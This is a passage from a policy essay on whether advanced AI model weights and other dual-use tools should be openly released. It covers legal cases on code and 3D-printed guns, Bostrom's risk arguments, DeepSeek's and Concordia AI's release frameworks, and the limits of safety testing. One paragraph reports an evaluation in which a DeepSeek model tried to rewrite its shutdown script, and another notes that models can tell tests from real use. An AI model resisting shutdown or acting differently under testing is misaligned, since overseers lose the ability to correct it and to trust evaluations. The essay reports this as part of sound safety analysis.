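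Most of the letter concerns economics. Its signers argue that open weights let a hospital or a small firm adapt an advanced model without training one from scratch, keep its data to itself and avoid dependence on a single provider. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control of a model once it is released, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that closed models can also be stolen, misused or fail unnoticed, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Whether that last claim holds depends on evidence about attack and defence. The signers want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

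With that phrase, the signers commit to waiting for evidence, but they do not say how much harm someone would have to demonstrate. They also propose no penalties for people who misuse a model, so their case for open tools is much fuller than their case for punishing misuse. The only attacks they discuss in the letter are cyberattacks. They do not mention biological weapons, the threat that most worries the people who would withhold models.

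Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, allows that some of the concern is probably genuine but argues that the companies that signed the letter opposing a ban all have a business interest in preventing one. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and it would also benefit from the public help the letter requests in expanding access to computing power. Replit builds its service on other companies' models, so it gains from cheap ones. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way because it sells closed models, but Forlini suggests that it may fear letting the government decide which models a company can offer.

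The charge is a reason to check the signers' claims, especially the convenient ones, but it does not refute them. As Stout points out, it also applies to companies that sell closed models, which would gain from a ban on free competitors. Many earlier defenders of open tools had much less money at stake.

### Encryption code as speech

In the 1990s the US government controlled the export of strong encryption because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. Posting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it, so it required a licence. Two professors who wanted to publish their code sued, arguing that a program is speech. If so, requiring a licence was censorship before publication, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution almost never permits.

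Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption algorithm and wanted to discuss it with other researchers. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with him. The majority relied on the difference between source code, which a programmer writes and other people can read, and object code, the translation that a machine runs. Cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work, so the majority considered their use of it expression. The dissenting judge called source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a later appeals court opinion, reviews Bernstein's case and the ones that followed.

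Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show his students how computers work. Officials had told him he could export the same material in a printed textbook without a licence. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled for him on the main point, holding that the First Amendment protects source code, and went further than the Ninth Circuit had. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

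Neither professor won a lasting ruling that barred the government from restricting code. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein decision to rehear the case, but never did because the dispute became moot. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which allows the government to restrict speech if doing so serves an important interest and burdens no more speech than necessary. By then the government had largely given way. In January 2000 it relaxed the export rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code after notifying officials.

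A third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), showed that the government can restrict a program under intermediate scrutiny even when a court treats the program as speech. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers communicate through code, but it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs because the ban targeted what the program made a computer do. People who quote the slogan "code is speech" tend to leave this case out.

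### Rocket propellant

Amateur rocketeers won a more complete victory without a free-speech claim. Their larger motors burn ammonium perchlorate composite propellant, a rubbery solid fuel similar to the one in the space shuttle's boosters. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had listed the propellant as an explosive, so buyers of the larger motors needed federal permits and approved storage. Two hobby groups, the Tripoli Rocketry Association and the National Association of Rocketry, sued the agency in 2000.

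Federal law treats a material as an explosive if its primary or common purpose is "to function by explosion". ATF argued that the propellant qualified because it deflagrates, meaning it burns very fast. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington found this explanation incoherent. The agency had set no standard for telling deflagration from ordinary burning and had offered no figures for how fast the propellant burns in a rocket motor. ATF gave new reasoning, but in March 2009 Judge Reggie Walton found that inadequate too and struck down the classification. ATF then took the propellant off its list.

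The rocketeers won because ATF could not support its claim about the material. The case supports placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a tool, but it gives little support to the view that hobby tools should be free of rules. ATF could have kept the classification if it had produced a sound standard and measurements showing that the material met it. The hobby's own rules also require rocketeers to pass certification flights before they can buy the most powerful motors. The judges did not have to decide how often people would misuse the fuel, so the case gives little guidance on tools that really are dangerous.

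### Printable guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing gun parts and, in one case, a complete single-shot plastic pistol. Such guns have no serial numbers, so the police cannot easily trace them. In 2013, the State Department ordered the company to take down its first files under arms-export rules, and it settled the resulting lawsuit in 2018. *Is Code Protected Speech?* recounts that New Jersey's attorney general then sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and that in November 2018 the state's legislature made it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state without a manufacturer's licence.

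The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, relied on the encryption cases. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against them. Judge Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, accepted that the First Amendment can cover code, but not that it covers all code. She rejected the comparison with sheet music because playing music is always expressive, whereas a program can do a job without expressing anything. Using an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach someone bank robbery, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. Under the ruling, courts must consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it conveys.

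The panel never applied this test to the files because the complaint listed many file types without explaining what each contained or how people used it, and the plaintiffs had turned down a chance to add details. Both sides have since stretched the result. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from the legal arm of a gun-control group, presents it as confirmation that states may restrict such files. In *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), the Second Amendment Foundation, which was on the losing side, blames legal technicalities. The technicalities did decide this case, but the new test will make later ones harder for publishers, who, at least in the Third Circuit, can no longer rely on the general claim that code is speech.

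The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) ask in their Supreme Court petition whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey had waived its right to respond, but the Supreme Court ordered it to do so by 26 October (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). A single justice can prompt such an order, so it is weak evidence of the likely outcome.

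In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided in March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld by seven votes to two an ATF rule on kits that let a buyer assemble an untraceable gun at home. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that at least some of these kits count as firearms under the Gun Control Act of 1968, which covers weapons that a person can readily convert to fire a shot. Sellers of those kits therefore need licences and must add serial numbers and run background checks. The decision interpreted a statute about goods that companies sell, and it did not extend to the design files and printers used to make guns.

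States have gone further. California's AB 1263 of 2025 widened liability for people who knowingly help others make guns illegally, including by supplying the code. In May 2026 New York passed a law that bans distributing gun files, bans possessing them with intent to make guns without a licence, and sets up a ban on selling 3D printers that lack technology to block gun parts (The Reload, *New York Bans Digital Gun Files, Aims at 3D-Printers Capable of Using*, 2026). A supporter of punished misuse could accept the possession rule, because prosecutors have to prove what the person meant to do. The printer rule applies to every buyer except licensed gun businesses. Lieb notes that about a third of states already regulated home-built guns, but those laws applied to the people who made them rather than to the equipment.

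California followed on 26 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2047, a bill on 3D printers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). Its sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argued against waiting for a crime because a printed gun leaves no paper trail, and said the state should stop it "at the source" (*Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates*, 2026). The main requirement exempts existing printers and cannot take effect until ASTM, a standards body, acts (Udinmwen, *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, 2026). The software used to detect gun components may also mistake ordinary machine parts for them.

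Mistakes of that kind matter because gun parts are such a small share of what people print. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and that the software blocks 90 per cent of gun parts and 1 per cent of everything else. In a million jobs, it would stop 90 gun parts and 9,999 lawful objects, or about 111 lawful prints for every gun part. Legislators might still accept that trade, since a shooting does far more harm than a spoiled print. But people who use the printers would also lose some privacy. *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes New York's requirement as surveillance and censorship of artists, researchers, engineers and hobbyists.

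The crime figures are inconclusive. According to a Justice Department report that Lieb cites, police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but nobody knows how many were printed. In California, the number of such guns recovered in crimes fell by 17 per cent in 2025 and was 37 per cent lower than in 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). That decline came before the printer law, which suggests a state can reduce the problem without controlling printers. However, reported gun homicides in California also fell by 19 per cent in 2025, so the drop in recovered guns may have little to do with any rule on homemade guns.

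### Where punishment fails

A printed pistol is a fairly easy case for this position, because the harm from one gun is limited and the police can often find the person who fired it. The threat of prison is much weaker against an attacker who expects to die. Sentences also reach a maximum long before the harm does, so someone who would get life imprisonment for killing ten people faces no greater punishment for killing ten thousand.

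Compensation has a similar limit. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability after an accident with safety rules before it. He argued that liability works well when people know the risks of their own activity better than a regulator does, and that it is cheap to run because courts deal only with cases in which harm occurs. It works badly when the person responsible could not pay for the damage or might never be sued. Both conditions are common in terrorism. Money cannot restore lives, and an attacker with $50,000 who causes $5 billion of damage could pay for only 0.001% of it.

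One argument from supporters of open tools is that criminal law can cover dangerous possession as well as attempts and conspiracies. Under US law, it is a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. Police can therefore act before an attack, without the government restricting every biology textbook or AI model. But they have to find out about the agent first, and they have few chances to do so when an attacker works alone and quietly with an offline model.

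Another reply is that restrictions would not stop suicidal attackers either. Someone ready to die can rent a truck, and taking open software away from hobbyists will not change that. This argument is convincing for trucks and probably for most hobby drones. It fails if a release lets an attacker kill on a scale that no available substitute can match, because an attacker without access to it would have to use something much less deadly.

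The most defensible reply is to concede an exception for catastrophic tools but require evidence before applying it. The rocketeers won on roughly that principle, and the signers of the July letter ask for something similar. This can work for gun files, because evidence accumulates with each crime and legislators can change the rules in response. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, the first demonstrated harm might be the pandemic itself, and by then the weights would be on thousands of computers. Supporters of openness who want evidence in time to act would therefore have to accept evidence from tests done before release.

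## The case for testing first and withholding the most dangerous releases

People who want testing before release accept much of the case for open tools. They would restrict only the few releases that could do catastrophic harm, which excludes cars, most drone software and most AI models. They argue that no prison sentence makes up for a pandemic, and that a developer cannot take back a published model. When many developers have similar technology, they add, one careless publisher can give it to everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues developed much of the theory behind these arguments.

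### A technology nobody can un-invent

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than good policy.

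Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atom bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would have made students guess at the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery, and eventually someone who opposed the ban would have published. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed even though governments confiscate glass and batteries.

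Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

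Those few people matter because the world's population is so large. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon (an invented figure), that is about 800 people in a world of eight billion. The laws and social pressure that restrain everyone else would not be enough. Bostrom adds that the more destructive a single use is, the more difficult it can be and still endanger the world.

He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. A commenter on one critical essay, *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, points out that he argues mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious use of some biological technology could kill billions. Critics sometimes overlook that condition and read him as simply calling for surveillance. Testing before release is a much milder measure. If developers could recognise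 a black ball before publishing it, states would have less need to watch everybody afterwards. But this works only if every developer who finds one holds it back.

### Why one mistaken publisher is enough

Even among people with good intentions, that kind of restraint is less likely than one might expect. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action that affects the rest. If each follows their own judgement, the action goes ahead more often than it should, because the person who most overestimates its value can take it alone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much.

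A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each of *n* developers has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If they make their mistakes independently:

chance that someone publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each developer has a 5 per cent chance (*p*) of publishing by mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 30 per cent among seven developers and 64 per cent among twenty, even though none of them is reckless. If the seven followed a majority vote, they would publish by mistake only about once in 5,000 cases. Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. That lowers the 30 per cent figure but also makes majority votes less reliable.

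The published version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), recommends that people in this position defer more to the group. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that history does not support this advice, as Bostrom and his colleagues concede. Many advances came from people who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval. The same arithmetic also applies to excessive caution. If any one of seven reviewers could veto a release, and each wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the good ones, together they would block about 30 per cent of the good ones. Deference is therefore justified only for releases whose worst outcome is both very bad and permanent. For ordinary software, someone who publishes too early usually does limited damage, and everyone learns from it.

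### Anthropic's position

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the July 2026 open letter within days. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that he considers open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

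Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, a danger that doesn't depend on whether the model can be downloaded. His second concern is the misuse of AI in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed models here, because the developer gives up control of them. He therefore wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

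Amodei also rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants tests to settle such questions, but testing a model can show only what it can do, not how fast a country can vaccinate its population. He also leaves open who would run the tests, what result would count as failure and what would happen to a model that failed. Several recent schemes try to fill in those details.

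### Opening a model by degrees

A developer planning a staged release might first let a few security firms try the model, then offer it to paying customers through a website, and publish the weights last, if at all. Righetti and Boulanin list other intermediate options, such as leaving problematic details out of a publication or releasing a version with reduced functions. The developer can stop at any step before it publishes the weights.

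The Chinese company Z.AI followed this sequence with its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, the company cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

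**DeepSeek's three tiers.** On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, published a policy on when it will release weights. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company assigns each model a separate tier in each area. So a model could be in the lowest tier for biology and the highest for cyberattacks.

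| Tier | Compared with other models in that risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", strict safeguards and approval by its ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers staged release |
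| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, plus a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

DeepSeek approves its online service and its downloadable weights separately, so a model can qualify for one but not the other. It must also switch off its online service's filters when it tests a model it plans to publish. Those filters can make a large difference. In an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 per cent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

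L1 is the weak point because DeepSeek defines that tier by what other developers have already published. If a rival released a model that could help beginners make a pathogen, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would still fall into this lowest tier. Small increases in risk could add up, as they can whenever the baseline moves. Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek will also record each model's cumulative contribution to risk and hold back any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. These measures would fix this weakness if the company applies them strictly to L1 models. Cheng also asks how anyone will quantify the safety margin that L3 requires.

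**Concordia AI and Z.AI's wider margin.** The framework from November 2026 depends less on rankings. Concordia AI and Z.AI ask developers to judge four things together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what supervision people will use the model;
- the threat source, meaning who might cause harm with it;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model makes possible without added safeguards;
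- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same model might therefore be acceptable in a country with good cyber defences and too dangerous in one without them, although people in both countries can download it once the weights are public.

Concordia AI and Z.AI set a lower capability limit for open models than for closed ones. To see why, suppose a company's filters and account bans prevent 90 per cent of the misuse of a closed model. Publishing the same model openly would allow ten times as much misuse, so an open model has to be much less dangerous to begin with to end up at the same level of harm. The developer also has to consider how capable a skilled, well-funded group could make the model by modifying it, even if most attackers are amateurs,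 because the group could share its modified version with them.

The result places a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers may publish green models in full, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards. They stage or restrict the release of yellow models and suspend the release of red ones. The framework has no numerical limits and relies on overall judgement, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

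*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from a Brussels research institute, proposes granting AI models openness in proportion to their demonstrated safety. Most models could remain fully open. A model that exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers with checked credentials, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them use the model without obtaining its weights. Public AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

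The sandbox is much safer than the restricted download, since a credentialed researcher can still leak a file or have it stolen. But it rules out some safety research that requires direct access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Under their scheme, a developer who cannot show that a powerful model is safe should not release it openly. Under DeepSeek's L1, by contrast, a model qualifies largely by being weaker than something already available.

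### A roadmap for open robotics

Robotics has far fewer rules than biology, and Righetti and Boulanin would like roboticists to develop their own before governments impose clumsy ones. One tool they suggest is a standard risk matrix. A researcher scores the likelihood of misuse and the severity of its consequences, each from 1 to 3, then multiplies the two. Surgical robots would score lower than drone flight software, which is easier to misuse directly and can cause harm over a wider area. Depending on the result, the researcher can accept the risk, reduce it, avoid it by not publishing, or pass it on by alerting a government or colleagues.

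The matrix works reasonably well for ordinary projects but badly for catastrophes. An unlikely disaster scores 1 × 3 = 3, the same as a frequent nuisance, and a release that might kill ten people can get the same severity score of 3 as one that might kill a million. The example that Righetti and Boulanin print is also ambiguous about an overall score of 3, which is medium in some cells of the grid but low in the key beneath it. A laboratory that used the matrix would need a separate rule for extreme harm.

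Their roadmap has four parts. Universities would teach dual-use risk in ordinary robotics courses rather than in a separate ethics class. Funders, journals and conferences would reward risk assessment, for instance by reviewing it as part of a paper or giving prizes for it. The field would screen high-risk papers and put the riskiest code behind identity checks, like those gene synthesis companies already run on their customers. Finally, roboticists would agree on red lines, meaning uses they refuse to support, and write them into licences.

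The teaching could start immediately. Red lines will take longer because states have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and remain divided. Righetti and Boulanin also acknowledge that self-imposed rules may give little legal basis for holding anyone to account. Identity checks would do little to restrict access to Betaflight or ArduPilot, whose code is already public. A staged release has to begin before the first full release, which is difficult for volunteer projects that develop in public from the start.

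### Testing an open model at its worst

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous the models could become if a capable attacker modified them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares modified versions of gpt-oss with o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI, and with other developers' open models on biology and cybersecurity.

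Even the modified versions performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to the decision to release it.

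The assessment was right to test a modified model, because an attacker will use that rather than the version on the developer's website. But its results were reassuring partly by comparison with other models. Gpt-oss added little because similar models were already public, and o3 counted as safe enough by a standard that OpenAI had set for itself. Özcan and colleagues, writing shortly before the release, welcomed OpenAI's decision to delay it for further safety work but noted that the process was voluntary and had no outside oversight.

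### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If developers could make the published model itself less dangerous, they would have to withhold fewer models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not achieve this, since users can often undo that training. Methods meant to remove dangerous facts from a finished model have also proved fragile.

Filtering the training data looks more promising. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

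These were small models by current standards, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Concordia AI and Z.AI add that researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities. Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a company can remove papers on pathogens and keep a useful general model, whereas much of the skill needed to break into software is ordinary programming skill. Even in biology, filtering may remove information that legitimate virologists need.

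Modular training might reduce that drawback. A developer confines selected abilities to separate parts of the model during training, then leaves those parts out of the public release. In principle, vetted laboratories could still use the complete version. Amodei cites work by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio as promising for open-weight models, but Concordia AI and Z.AI say the approach has so far been demonstrated only at small scale. Until someone shows that it works in a large model and that outsiders cannot easily restore the removed abilities, it does not justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

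### Can the tests be trusted?

All these schemes need tests that detect dangerous capabilities, and tests miss some. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out that a model had reached the next danger threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with its current methods. Some models can distinguish tests from real use. A published model may also gain abilities after release, when somebody connects it to new tools.

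Imperfect tests reduce the risk of publishing a dangerous model but don't eliminate it. Suppose that one model in 20 is too dangerous to publish, and that tests catch 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and raise no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, down from 5 per cent. But if developers publish 50 models that pass, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 41 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Concordia AI and Z.AI want a margin of safety on top of a test result. Requiring proof of safety, however, would force developers to withhold every advanced model, because none could be proved safe.

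Developers also mostly judge themselves. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts when it sees a need. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the company did not appear to have done any safety tests before it released its v3.2 model in December 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The December policy may be a real change, but DeepSeek has yet to show that it will hold back a model it wants to publish.

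Better-regarded companies have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' safety policies in four areas of risk management and found median scores between 16 and 21 per cent. Some commitments had become weaker over time without clear justification. The scores are low partly because the standard includes some practices that are still being developed. Outside evaluators can help, and DeepSeek deserves some credit for commissioning Concordia AI to examine a model and allowing the unflattering results to be published. But a developer that chooses its evaluator can choose a more lenient one next time. Only a body that developers cannot dismiss would solve this, which is why there are proposals to make testing a legal duty.

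### Who gains, and who publishes anyway

Critics suspect that testing rules would protect companies with closed models from free competitors. Amodei denies this is his aim, and his proposal is fairer to open developers than a ban, because it covers closed models and exempts small ones. But failing a test would be harder on open developers. A company with a closed model could add filters, watch its customers and try again, while an open developer would have to change the model itself or withhold the weights. Amodei's other two proposals, tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against companies that copy closed models by collecting their answers, would also hurt several of Anthropic's open-weight rivals.

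If open release really is riskier for a given model, a fair test will fail open models more often, just as a fair crash test fails more motorcycles than cars. A higher failure rate therefore doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it does mean that companies selling closed models should not write the tests or choose the thresholds. A sensible scheme would also keep testing affordable for non-profit developers and publish its reasons for each refusal, so outsiders could check whether the evidence supported it.

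The hardest objection to answer is that a rival may publish anyway. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic flagged its Claude Opus 4 as potentially able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept it closed. By July, DeepSeek's freely downloadable R1 was ahead of it on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but nobody outside the two companies could easily check.

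One developer's restraint can still delay harm. If publishing a model would add 500 deaths a year, as in the higher invented estimate for pathogens, and a rival will publish an equivalent in six months, waiting prevents about 250 deaths on average. Governments and companies could also use those months to fix software or improve vaccines, although lawful users would lose six months of benefits. The delay helps most when the developer is well ahead of everyone else, and does almost nothing when an equivalent model is already public. DeepSeek's comparison with existing models is partly sensible for this reason, provided that somebody also tracks the total risk.

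A longer delay needs agreement among developers in several countries. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that this means persuading the Chinese government to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. DeepSeek's policy is some support for this view, since it covers biological risk and uses red-line categories from a framework written by Chinese organisations. But it binds only DeepSeek, and other developers in China, America and Europe can each still decide on their own to publish.

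## The case for controlling materials, services and targets instead

If developers in several countries can each decide to publish, one of them may well release a dangerous model. Supporters of a third position would therefore let most tools spread and act on the other things an attack requires. Someone with instructions for a bomb still needs chemicals, and someone with the genetic sequence of a virus still needs DNA, equipment and a place to work. A chokepoint is a scarce input or service that an attacker needs and that somebody can control. Governments can also protect potential victims, for instance by stockpiling vaccines or putting barriers around a crowded street.

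Controls on materials, services and targets work against every model at once, whichever company or country it came from, including copies already on people's computers. In the higher invented estimate for pathogens, a model's help added 500 deaths a year. If checks on DNA orders stopped four in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, they would cut that to 100.

### Three versions of the argument for AI

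In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that governments can keep track of the most advanced models because training one takes enormous computing power. But they will struggle to contain a fixed capability, such as helping a novice break into the power grid, because the cost of matching any given level of performance keeps falling. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

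Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use it to train the operators of power and water systems, build better tools against hacking, screen DNA orders, develop broad vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. She presents this list as a sketch because she is not an expert in biology or cybersecurity. She would also lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying their open release,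 so her plan includes some of the withholding that the second position favors.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. It sorts the options into avoiding, defending against and remedying harmful uses. For a cyberattack on a hospital, that might mean deterring the attackers, isolating the most important machines, and restoring patient records from backups. Society would have to assess the risks, choose responses and carry them out, and repeat this as AI changes. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on models.

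Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the marginal-risk framework, give adaptation a larger role. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk and warns that drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI could make things much worse. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, notes that restraining nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, the restrictions were only partly enforceable, and only because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. They consider AI nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

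These writers disagree most about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take years to change how they work. But slow adoption offers little protection here, since a hospital has to test and buy a new defence while a criminal can use a new model the day it appears. Toner, by contrast, thought in 2025 that the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun, and she is pessimistic about the world's chances if several such threats arrive within a few years. Her argument also excludes the danger of AI systems escaping human control, which Bernardi and colleagues include among their examples.

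### Explosive precursors

Governments have years of experience controlling explosive precursors, chemicals with ordinary uses that can also be made into a bomb. A European Commission report lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London's Parsons Green in 2017, and Lyon in 2019.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) has applied since February 2021 and divides precursors into two groups. Members of the public may not buy or possess restricted chemicals above a set concentration. For hydrogen peroxide the limit is 12 per cent, so household antiseptic, usually about 3 per cent, stays on open sale. Each country can license private users for stronger solutions, up to 35 per cent. Anyone can buy chemicals in the other group, but sellers must watch for suspicious buyers.

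According to EUbusiness, governments must carry out security screening, including a criminal background check, before issuing a licence, and the 2019 rules added sulphuric acid and ammonium nitrate to the restricted list. Sellers must tell their staff and customers about the restrictions, check that a buyer is entitled to a restricted chemical, and report suspicious transactions, thefts and significant disappearances within 24 hours, according to the UK government's *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland*.

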